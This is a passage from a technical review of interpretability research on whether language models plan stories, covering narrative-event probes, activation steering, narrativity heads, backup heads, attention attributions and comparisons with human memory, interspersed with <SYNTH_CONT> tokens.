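They also trained two predictors that saw only the text so far, a kind most earlier probing studies lacked. Both used a Gemini model that turns a passage into 3,072 numbers. One applied it to the whole text so far, and the other applied it to each stretch between event endings and averaged the results. The table gives scores averaged over the three labels.

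| Model | Next event: base rate | Next event: better text predictor | Next event: probe | Four events ahead: probe minus base rate | Four events ahead: probe minus better text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 | +0.094 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 | +0.102 | −0.017 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.754 | +0.160 | −0.022 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 | +0.075 | −0.019 |

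In every model, the probes beat the base rate for at least the next four events, and in Gemma for the next nine. But they significantly beat both text predictors only for the next event. Four events ahead, the better text predictor slightly outperformed the probe in three of the four models, and the probe's small advantage in the fourth, OLMo, could be chance.

The longer horizon therefore gives little reason to think that a model has prepared several events. Once a story has turned into a family feud, more social events are likely while the feud lasts, and a predictor can infer this from the text alone. Jung and colleagues likewise suggest that characters, relationships and unresolved conflicts make certain kinds of event likely without determining which one will happen.

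The advantage for the next event is more interesting. Events are on average 344 characters, or roughly 60 words, apart, so the hidden state often makes something about the coming event easier to read before the model has written the sentences in between. But the state at the end of an event also has to predict the next token, and an opening such as "She turned to" already suggests a different kind of event from "Outside". The advantage could therefore be a case of breadcrumbs, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge.

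A stronger text predictor might also narrow the gap. Given only the last three sentences, the Gemini model did better than either main text predictor on three of the four models' stories, but still worse than the probes (0.622 against 0.701 for OLMo). The probes in the table come from layers at a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.60, so the information is readable well before the last layers.

### Steering the mix of events

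Decodability doesn't show use, so Jung and colleagues also tried steering. They took the direction that the probe for the next social event had learned, scaled it to a length of one, and added it to the hidden state at one layer:

new state = h ± k · s · v

Here v is the direction, s is the standard deviation of the model's natural states along it, and k is the strength, from 1 to 32. They applied the change at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then wrote. Their main experiment used OLMo, with 100 stories per condition. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the average share of a story's events that were social.

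| Strength | Steered towards social events | Steered away from them | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

At a steering strength of 16, stories averaged 4.61 social events when steered towards them and 1.44 when steered away, compared with 3.61 without steering. Strengths of 8 and below did not reliably shift the share of social events in both directions.

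The intervention was not very selective. Steering towards social events at strength 16 also lowered the share of internal events by 7 points and of world-state events by 10. At strength 32, the writing got worse. Of the 100 stories steered towards social events, the annotating model flagged eight for disruptive repetition and five for a breakdown of the narrative, and found no events in seven. These groups may overlap.

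The method failed in Gemma, even though Gemma's events were the easiest to predict. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering strengths of up to 4 had no clear effect. At 8, steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, and the narrative broke down in 22 of the 30 stories steered one way and 29 of the 30 steered the other. At 16 and 32, every steered story broke down and none contained an event. A direction can therefore predict the next event well without giving researchers a way to control it.

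Even the success in OLMo is weak evidence of a plan. A strength of 16 pushes the state 16 standard deviations along the direction, far outside its normal range, and the push continues through the whole story. The direction may work like a standing instruction to write about relationships. To show that the state at the end of one event determines the next event, a researcher would have to change the state only at that point, ideally by patching in a state from another run. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that OLMo uses the direction without steering.

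### Heads, neurons and features that respond to narrative

Jung and colleagues measured the whole hidden state, so their results don't show which components contributed. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for individual components that respond to a different property, narrativity, which is how much a text reads like a story. A text's narrativity is the average of three scores from 1 to 5: how far it centres on particular characters, how clearly its events follow one another, and how vivid a world it creates.

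They used 13,530 short passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, memoirs, book reviews and legal contracts. Three language models scored the passages. For each attention head, the researchers then calculated the average size (length as a vector) of its output over a passage, before the matrix W_O, and correlated this with narrativity. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. With n texts and no ties, it is

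ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a text's two ranks. Suppose a contract, a book review, a biography, a memoir and a fairy tale have narrativity scores of 1.2, 2.0, 3.1, 4.0 and 4.6, and the head's average output sizes on them are 0.8, 1.1, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.4. In order of narrativity, the texts rank 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 by output size. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues selected every component with a correlation of at least 0.5, so they would have selected this invented head.

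They applied the same rule to the activations of feed-forward neurons and sparse features. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which work much like transcoders but reconstruct the residual stream instead of approximating a feed-forward network.

To test whether the selected components matter more for stories, they ablated each set and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose on 394 other passages, which people had scored for narrativity. They then correlated the rise in loss with these scores. A correlation near 1 means that the loss increase grew steadily as the passages became more story-like.

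| Model | Heads | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 heads, −0.01 | 2,534 neurons, 0.84 | 695 features, 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 heads, 0.13 | 3,470 neurons, 0.65 | 2,529 features, 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 heads, 0.27 | 4,157 neurons, 0.65 | 1,211 features, 0.84 |

Same-sized random sets of heads gave values between −0.06 and 0.07. GPT-2's two heads were no more specific to narrative than random ones, and those in Gemma and Llama were only slightly more so.

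The difference was just as clear when the models wrote. Liu and colleagues asked Gemma and Llama for stories and explanations on 90 topics and had two other language models score the results. Ablating the sparse features lowered the score for characters by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, while ablating the neurons lowered it by 0.67 and 0.43. Ablating the heads changed no score by more than 0.20 points, about as much as ablating random heads did. For example, when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote a first-person account of a fall. Without the features most closely related to characters, it began "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience" and then gave instructions.

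Attention heads may still contribute a lot to narrative. The features come from the residual stream, so ablating them can remove information that heads supplied. The sets also differ greatly in size. Liu and colleagues caution against ranking the types of component by these effects.

Selecting heads by the size of their output is also likely to miss the most relevant ones. A retrieval head might produce outputs of about the same size when it retrieves a character's name in a novel and a party's name in a contract. The correlation between its output size and narrativity would then be close to zero, even though the model might depend on the head to process the novel. LOCOS avoids this problem for retrieval by measuring whether the head's output points towards the answer.

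A high correlation can also come from something more superficial than narrative. One Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86 has the automatic description "punctuation and sentence endings". The feature may respond to the style of the story passages or to information that the model stores at full stops, and we can't tell which from the description.

Ablating the features did affect the models' ability to choose the better of two endings for a four-sentence story, which requires following the story. In English, it lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than ablating random features in Gemma, and by 6.4 more in Llama. On elementary science questions, it did no more harm than ablating random features. The features therefore help the models process narrative, but the study doesn't show that any of them represents what happens in a particular story. The passages used to find them had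 a median length of 104 words, too short to contain much of a plot.

### Which chapters a model attends to

Summarising a novel requires selecting the parts of the plot that matter. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine language models. The novels averaged about 147,000 tokens. The models wrote summaries with and without Wikipedia's guidelines, and with either the full text or only the title and author. Another language model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. On four novels that people had also matched, its F1 score was 80 out of 100, so some of the matches are wrong.

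The human summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, while most of the models emphasised the endings. If 0 is the start of a novel and 1 is the end, the average position of the matched chapters was 0.54 for people and 0.57 for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This difference is only about one chapter in a novel of average length (32 chapters), but GPT 5.4 also showed a visible spike in the final segment. The models emphasised endings more when they had the full text (0.56 to 0.57 on average) than when they had only the title (0.53), so the bias seems to come at least partly from how they process the text they are given, rather than only from what they remember about famous books.

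These figures describe only what the models wrote. To relate that to where the heads attended, Hicke and colleagues examined one model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, on four of the novels. Most of this model's layers use a form of attention that doesn't give each earlier token its own weight, so the researchers measured only the eight layers with ordinary attention. For each summary sentence, they averaged the attention over these layers and over the sentence's tokens, then checked whether the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described.

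| Novel | Chapters | Match without Wikipedia's guidelines | Match with the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carmilla* | 17 | 86% | 95% |
| *Kazan* | 27 | 75% | 79% |
| *Kim* | 15 | 41% | 70% |
| *Rookwood* | 51 | 25% | 33% |

The average was 63%, and every figure was above chance. So while writing a sentence, the model often attends most to a chapter that the sentence describes. Across chapters, the correlation between attention and the number of summary sentences was weaker, at 0.32. Chapter length could explain part of this correlation, because a long chapter has more tokens to attend to and more events to summarise.

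Matches were less common in longer novels, and Hicke and colleagues suggest this may contribute to poor summaries. Four novels are too few to establish this, and nobody changed the model's attention to see whether the summaries improved.

The result fits two accounts of how the model condenses a chapter. Heads could be gathering details from all over the chapter as the model writes, much as the heads studied by Shan and colleagues gathered scattered records about cities. Or they could be attending to a few tokens inside the chapter that summarize it. Both would put attention on the same chapter, and these figures are averages, so they can't separate the two accounts. That would require measurements for individual heads and tokens, followed by ablation.

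The comparison with people is also limited to Wikipedia's summaries, which show what their writers considered worth including but not what they looked back at or remembered while writing.

### Reading a plan that is already on the page

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes a plan before the story, so that it has a plan to attend to. The researchers, at the company Pageshift Entertainment, had language models summarise about 6,000 public-domain books scene by scene, then by chapter, and finally as a whole. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to work in the opposite direction. Given a request, it writes a short preview of the book, a plan with characters and story arcs, and the first chapter. For each later chapter, it writes a more detailed plan and then the text. The plans and other preparatory notes make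 up 39% of the training data.

Zierstek and colleagues then measured where the model attended as it wrote. While writing later chapters, it still attended strongly to the plan, which might be tens of thousands of tokens back. This is a clear case of the model attending to distant text because that text bears on what it has yet to write.

But attending to a plan doesn't guarantee following it. A separate evaluation rated how closely each chapter followed its own plan on a scale from 1 to 7, then converted the ratings to percentages. The first chapter scored 73.1% (about 5.4 on the original scale), the second 65.4%, and the last one evaluated 50.8% (about 4.0), with some chapters in between as low as 37.2%. Because these are converted ratings, a score of 50.8% doesn't mean that half of the planned events were missing. Still, the model followed its plans less closely as the book went on, and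 Zierstek and colleagues consider the result insufficient for reliable book-length writing.

A written plan also differs from the plans researchers looked for in couplets. If the notes include the brother's death at sea, those words are part of the text so far. A head can retrieve them in chapter 20 just as it retrieves a hidden sentence about San Francisco, so no hidden state has to represent the death in advance. An unwritten plan would have to exist in the hidden states at tokens whose text doesn't contain it, as the rhyme did at Gemma's newline. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning excludes written plans for this reason. It would also exclude story-writing systems that search through possible plots and pass the chosen one to the model as text.

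To test whether a model uses a written plan, a researcher can edit the plan and have the model write the chapter again. For example, if the plan says that a character's brother "dies at sea", the researcher can change this to "returns home" and check whether the brother survives in the new chapter. If the plan isn't written down, the researcher has to test for it by patching or steering the model's activations.

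The study also does not show how the model produced the plan. The model may have settled on the brother's death several sentences before writing "dies at sea", or only when it reached the word "dies". Attention from later chapters back to the finished plan cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### The search for a head that carries a plot

None of these four studies identifies a head that writes a plot summary into the residual stream, or one that carries information about a particular later event. A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no other study that does, but it could have missed one.

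The closest evidence from heads comes from the story-ending task. In English, ablating Llama's 28 narrativity heads lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than ablating random heads. In Russian, Chinese and Hindi, the difference was 1.8 to 2.8 points. A model needs some record of a story to choose its ending, so these heads may help to build or read that record. But the effect is small, it comes from ablating all 28 heads together, and the model was choosing between two endings already in its input. On questions about personal stories from blogs, results were 2.2 points better after ablating these heads than after ablating random ones. Liu and colleagues didn't examine the heads' outputs.

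Existing methods could test for such a head more directly. A researcher could write pairs of story openings that differ in one fact that affects later events, such as whether a warning letter arrives or burns, and follow both with the same neutral paragraph. The researcher could then use path patching to copy only selected heads' outputs at the end of that paragraph from one run to the other. If the brother avoided the trap in the new continuation, those heads would have carried information that affected the plot. To show that they carried the coming event itself, and not just the fact about the letter, the researcher would also need pairs in which different openings lead to the same event.

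Measuring the outcome would take more work than in the rhyme experiments. No single token represents an escape, so the researcher couldn't just compare two logits, and a model that samples its words may write a different event each time even without patching. The test would need many continuations per pair and a reliable way to label the events in them. Jung and colleagues' annotation method could supply the labels if it recorded specific events as well as broad types.

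Testing whether a head's output summarizes the plot would be harder still, because changing one fact in the story wouldn't be enough. The test would have to show that the output preserves several facts and how they relate, and that later text depends on that output even when other heads can't attend to the original sentences.

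## Whether one head has one job

Some attention heads do several unrelated things, and some behaviours involve several heads at once. Researchers usually name a head after the task on which they found it, as with retrieval heads and gaze heads, so the name can wrongly suggest that the head does only that task and that no other head does it. Small groups of heads can still have specific effects, so a name such as "planning head" could be justified, but only with evidence from more than one task.

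### Heads outside the task that named them

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a tool for examining heads on a broad sample of text. One head they examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku already had a name, the "line width" head, because earlier work had found that it helps to count the characters in the current line. On ordinary text, it did three things:

- It attended from one newline to an earlier one, which is the behaviour behind its name.
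- It attended from the end of a year to the beginning, as in 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776".
- It attended from one part of a long word to another, as from "ability" to "interpret".

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, which suggests that these are three different jobs. "Years" was too broad a description of the second job, because when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

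On multiple-choice questions, the "answer selection" head finds the correct option and copies its label, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In other texts, including a dialogue between two speakers, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied information from it. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general job, helping the model repeat something from the context. They aren't fully convinced, because they analysed only a few examples and can't yet describe the job precisely enough to test it.

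Another head uses rhymes that the model has already read to predict where a line ends. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matches the sounds, and then raises the probability of a newline. A researcher who had only couplets and attention weights might wrongly think that this head plans rhymes.

Testing a head on one task measures how often the head is active when the model does that task. Naming a head after a task implies the reverse, that the model is usually doing the task when the head is active. Suppose one token in 100,000 answers a multiple-choice question, and a head is active at all of those tokens and at 1% of the others. The head would be active at every answer in a multiple-choice test, but only about one in 1,000 of the tokens where it was active would answer such a question.

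Attention patterns can also be misleading on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to respond, at least sometimes, to places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that each listed five cities, one of them in the wrong country, the head attended more from the country's name to the misplaced city than to any of the others.

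### One behaviour across several heads

Many language models have a "previous-token head", which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied this behaviour in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which can extend across every head in a layer. The query of head h at token i is then a sum over the pieces c:

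qᵢ(h) = Σ_c u_c(h) (v_c · xᵢ)

Each piece responds to one direction, v_c, in the token's vector and adds a different vector, u_c(h), to each head's query, so removing one piece can change all the heads at once.

In the model's second layer, one head put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but several others also attended to recent tokens. Ablating one query piece sharply reduced this attention in all the heads that had much of it, while ablating any other query piece made no distinguishable difference. The behaviour therefore depends on weights that span several heads, though it is clearest in one. These heads appear to read different parts of the earlier token's vector, so together they may carry more information than one head could.

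The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, newlines and some common words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. If a model stores summaries at punctuation, several heads might similarly share the work of reading them. But the model studied is very small, and the decomposition is only approximate. Bushnaq and colleagues could drastically change the model's output by searching hard for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces.

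### Attention superposition

A layer may perform more attention operations than it has heads, an arrangement researchers call attention superposition. Each operation would then be spread across several heads, which would also take part in other operations.

Two heads could share an operation. Suppose one gives "Maria" and "John" an attention weight of 0.4 each, while another gives 0.4 to "John" and none to "Maria". If the second head writes the negative of what the first would write for the same token, their contributions from "John" cancel and only the contribution from "Maria" remains. Together the heads select "Maria", although neither head's attention pattern shows this.

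Some evidence comes from training a replacement for an attention layer and studying how it divides the work. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared two kinds of replacement. Features in the first kind could combine several of the original heads, while features in the second could each use only one. The second kind usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacements with thousands of narrow heads and found that about 25% of the operations these heads learned were spread across several original heads.

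These results are suggestive, but a replacement may not divide the work as the original model does. Luger and colleagues say they have no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together. The previous-token behaviour doesn't meet that standard, because it is visible in individual heads.

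A head can also have several jobs without superposition. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write the results of unrelated jobs in different directions, and later layers can separate them without information from other heads. Luger and colleagues don't know whether this explains the line width head.

### When ablation changes little

Backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation, and *Interpretability in the Wild* found a well-known example in GPT-2 small. When the prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three "name mover" heads help the model write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does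 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

If ablating a head has little effect, the head may be irrelevant, it may be important but have backups, or it may itself be a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant head. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and look for a larger effect the second time. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with at most 67% for measurements from the intact model. It no longer found the backups when they replaced the main heads in the first removal with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

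Backups may not switch on in response to the loss, though. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the main signal. They describe a component's contribution to the answer as

contribution = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main signal is missing and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose "own" is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1.0 in the intact model and 0.5 after the ablation, an apparent repair of 1.5, although it followed the same rule throughout.

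Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components in four models that judged statements true or false. γ was reliable for 68 components and negative for 52 of those. In GPT-2's name-writing task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the main signal. The evidence covers only answers at a single token, so it may not apply to longer text. On either account, ablation can understate the importance of the main heads.

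Other parts of a model don't always compensate when a circuit is removed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive. A repeat search found no compact backup circuit in any of them, although it could have missed a more widely distributed one.

### Why a head attends to a particular token

Attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues used to study planned rhymes, can't show what a head does either. They hold attention weights fixed and add up the contributions of all the heads on each link, so they don't show why a head attended to a token or which heads carried the information. For a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Aunt Sally", the graph shows a strong link from the first "Sally" to the predicted one, but not how the model found that name.

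Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supply some of the missing information. They describe the vectors at both tokens as sums of features and split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ_a Σ_b z_a z_b (W_Q f_a) · (W_K f_b) + other terms

Feature a is at the attending token, and feature b is at the token it attends to. Each z is a feature's activation, and each f is its direction in the hidden state. The other terms cover constant biases and what the features don't capture. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions query-key attributions, and they also calculate how much of each link in the graph each head carries.

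In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". In both graphs, features at "banana" fed into the features behind the answer, but differences between the "banana" features didn't explain why the answers differed. Different heads carried the information in each prompt. The group they call concordance heads carried it in the "yellow" prompt, and the discordance heads carried it in the "red" prompt.

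The query-key attributions explain the switch. Suppose, for illustration, that the "yellow" feature has an activation of 2, the "banana" feature has an activation of 3, and the product of their transformed directions is 0.5 in a concordance head and −0.5 in a discordance head. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the concordance head's score and subtracts 3 from the discordance head's score. The concordance head therefore attends more to "banana" and passes on information that the statement is plausible. With "red" in place of "yellow", the signs are reversed.

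To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one only in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so their role extends beyond colours. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question.

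The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores of every other token. Kamath and colleagues have to look for this competition between tokens by hand. They also warn that their names for heads describe only what the heads do on the prompt they studied. In the "Aunt Sally" example, they had to intervene on about 3–10% of the model's heads to change the output. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads, which suggests that those heads had been compensating.

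### Small groups with specific effects

Some heads can still matter much more for one skill than for others. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing as few as five heads could reduce performance on a target skill by up to 60% while leaving unrelated skills largely intact. They studied mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The heads they selected using one set of mathematics problems also mattered on another set. LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B also mattered on benchmarks that Gema and colleagues had not used to select them.

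To find these heads, Bair and colleagues ablated many random groups and fitted the results to a simple sum:

accuracy ≈ baseline + Σ xⱼ, over the ablated heads j

The heads with the most negative x matter most. The sum treats interactions between heads as noise, so the method could underrate a head when another head can do its job well. Keeping the selected heads and removing most of the others also gave poor results, so the selected heads are necessary but can't do the task alone. Some "universal" heads mattered for many skills.

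Different groups of heads can also produce the same specific effect. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3 models for sets of heads sufficient for a task, repeating each search from ten random starting points. They found several sets with little overlap. On syntax and common-sense tasks, 57–75% of heads were useful in at least one search, but in most models fewer than 5% were useful in all ten. Mathematics depended more consistently on the same heads, with 18–38% useful in all ten searches. A head's role therefore depends partly on which other heads are active.

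A careful claim to have found a "summary head" or a "planning head" would need four kinds of evidence:

- **Behaviour on ordinary text.** Researchers should check what the head reads and writes in a broad sample, including the cases where it is most active. A summary head should condense earlier text in most of them, and a planning head should carry information that shapes later text.
- **Random-head controls.** Ablating or patching the same number of random heads from the same layers should have much less effect. Groups that do similar overall damage make an even better control, as in Gong and colleagues' experiment.
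- **Tests on groups.** Researchers should test the head alone, together with similar heads, and after removing possible backups.
- **More than one model.** The same function should appear in other models, though not necessarily in the same layer.

The five rhyme heads in Gemma-3-27B passed tests as a group and in comparison with random heads, but only on five pairs of prompts in one model. Liu and colleagues selected narrativity heads from three models using varied text, but ablating them had little effect specific to stories. For now, it is safer to say that the five Gemma heads help carry a rhyme to the line break than to call them planning heads.

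## Comparison with human memory and human planning

Saying that a model "remembers" or "plans" can mislead in the same way as calling a component a "planning head". Both words cover several human abilities, and language models resemble some of these much more than others. A model keeps a fuller record of the text than a person could, but the record has no lasting effect on the model. Its look-ahead resembles how people prepare their next phrase in conversation more than how an author works out a plot.

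### The store, the reading and the condensed state

While a model generates text, a key-value cache stores the key and value that each head computed for every earlier token. Attention heads read from this cache, and what they read goes into the hidden state at the current token. That hidden state can also summarize earlier text, as the hidden states at commas summarized sentiment in Pythia.

The cache grows with the text, but the hidden state doesn't. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each key and value has 64 entries, so the cache gains

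2 × 12 × 12 × 64 = 18,432 numbers per token,

or about 18 million over 1,000 tokens. The hidden state at any one token and layer has 768 numbers, however long the text is.

The most relevant human abilities are working memory, which holds a few things in mind for a short time, and episodic memory, which records particular events in a person's past.

| | Capacity | Loss | Reconstruction | Lasting change |
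|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache | Every token up to the model's limit | None, unless the program discards entries | Entries stay as the model wrote them | None after the program clears it |
| Condensed hidden state | A fixed number of entries | Detail, as content from many tokens blends | Later layers work from the blend | None after the program clears it |
| Human working memory | About three or four items | Fades within seconds without rehearsal | People can regroup and rework the items | Little, unless the person learns them |
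| Human episodic memory | Very large | Details fade, often before the gist | People partly rebuild an event as they recall it | Can last for years, and recalling it can alter it |

The estimate of three or four items comes from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited on its research. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, both neuroscientists, point out that all past tokens are equally available to a model's attention, however far back they are. They add that a conversation doesn't change the model's long-term connections, so the model has no lasting episodic memory. A product can save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, but the model reads them like any other text in the prompt.

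People rarely keep such a complete record. *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor*, a study of how well language models predict brain activity, notes that memory limits prevent people from retaining detailed linguistic representations of what they have just read or heard. A reader who has finished a chapter can usually explain what happened but can't recite it. The condensed hidden state therefore resembles what a reader retains more closely than the cache does.

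Because of this difference, models and people also fail in different ways. When Shan and colleagues' models miscounted 20 records, every record was still in the cache. The models failed to read or combine the records correctly, whereas a person might have forgotten some of them.

### Induction heads and free recall

Induction heads offer the closest comparison between particular heads and human memory. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to write that token again. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) compared these heads with a theory of free recall in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*. In free recall experiments, people study a list of words and then name them in any order. After one word, they tend to name another from nearby in the list, more often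 moving forwards than backwards.

The theory, called the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, explains this with a context vector that changes a little with each word:

tᵢ = ρ tᵢ₋₁ + β cᵢ

Here tᵢ is the context after word i, cᵢ is what that word contributes, β controls how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps the vector's length at one. If β is 0.7 and the words are unrelated, ρ is about 0.71, and the three most recent words have weights of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.36 in the context, starting with the newest. Words studied close together therefore have similar contexts. Recalling a word can bring back its context, which then cues its neighbours. The cue favours later words because a word enters the context only after the person has studied it. In simulations, a β of 0.7 gave recall much like that of people, while a β of 1 replaced the whole context at each step and reproduced the list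 in exact order.

Ji-An and colleagues show that one known type of induction circuit works similarly. A head in an earlier layer finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then uses that position to find the next token, much as the theory uses context.

They also compared the two in GPT-2 small by giving it a random sequence of tokens twice. In the second pass, the strongest induction head gave higher attention scores to tokens within two positions of the earlier match than to those four or more positions away. It also favoured tokens after the match over those before it. They report that heads with this pattern often emerge in the middle and late layers of language models, and that ablation results suggest these heads help models learn from examples in the prompt.

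Part of the similarity comes from the definition of an induction head. Researchers identify these heads by their attention to the token after a match, so their scores should peak there. The higher scores for other nearby tokens are better evidence of a similarity, because copying the next token doesn't require them. The tasks also differ, because people recall a list they can no longer see, while the model still has the whole sequence in its cache. In the theory, studying a list changes the associations between words and contexts, but a head's weight matrices don't change as the model reads.

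### Heads and areas of the brain

In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) compared heads directly with brain activity, using functional MRI brain scans of people listening to stories. They divided the cortex into 1,000 small areas and tried to predict the activity in each from the outputs of the 144 heads in BERT, an early transformer. They fitted the predictions on part of each story and tested them on the rest.

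The heads' outputs predicted brain activity about as well as BERT's hidden states, and generally better than grammatical labels or word vectors that ignore context. Different heads were better at predicting activity in different areas, and this match followed gradients that corresponded to the head's layer and how far back it attended. In some language areas, heads whose outputs contained more information about certain grammatical relations also predicted activity better.

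Like a successful probe, this result shows that the heads' outputs contain information related to activity in those areas, but the brain might compute that information in a completely different way. BERT also reads the words on both sides of each word and doesn't write text one token at a time, so the study can't show whether heads that prepare for later text have a counterpart in the brain. BERT's input covered only the words heard during one scan and the 20 words before them, far less than a chapter.

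*Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* (2025) used a language model's hidden states to predict brain activity during conversation. Accuracy increased with the length of the context up to a point and then declined. It also rose and then fell across the model's layers, with a peak in the intermediate layers.

*Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks* (Tikochinski et al., 2025) used language models to predict brain activity in 219 people listening to stories. The models predicted it well only with contexts of up to a few dozen words. For brain areas that integrate information over long periods, predictions improved when the researchers combined this recent text with a running summary of the earlier story. This suggests that the brain keeps and updates a summary, while a model can go back to every earlier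 token. But a language model wrote the summaries, so the better predictions don't show that the brain's summary is in words or contains the same details.

### The global workspace claim

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) makes a broader comparison, based on global workspace theory. According to the theory, the brain does most of its processing in specialised systems that run separately. A small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once, and a person can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The paper presents evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has something with a similar function.

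The proposed workspace is the part of the hidden state that the Jacobian lens can read as words. About 25 word directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden state. They carry meaningful content between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

The researchers tested what the model could do without this content. At each token, they removed the ten most active word directions from the hidden state in a chosen band of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop the model from writing its answer.

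Even when suppression covered the widest band of layers, the model did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its scores for summaries, translations, sonnets and analogies fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model without any suppression. Accuracy on questions that required two facts in sequence fell almost to zero. The effect on school mathematics problems was much smaller when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from the text.

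Output length can't be the whole explanation, although small errors can build up over a long summary or sonnet and a classification takes only a word or two. The two-fact questions also have short answers, and written mathematics solutions are long. Swapping individual words in the model's hidden states gives more direct evidence. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the hidden states changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the intended answer for 70% of 50 such prompts.

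The sonnet scores are weak evidence about rhyme, since a poor sonnet can still rhyme. A test on one couplet gives better evidence. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model normally wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". The hidden state therefore held a particular word, not just a rhyme sound, and that word also affected the one before it.

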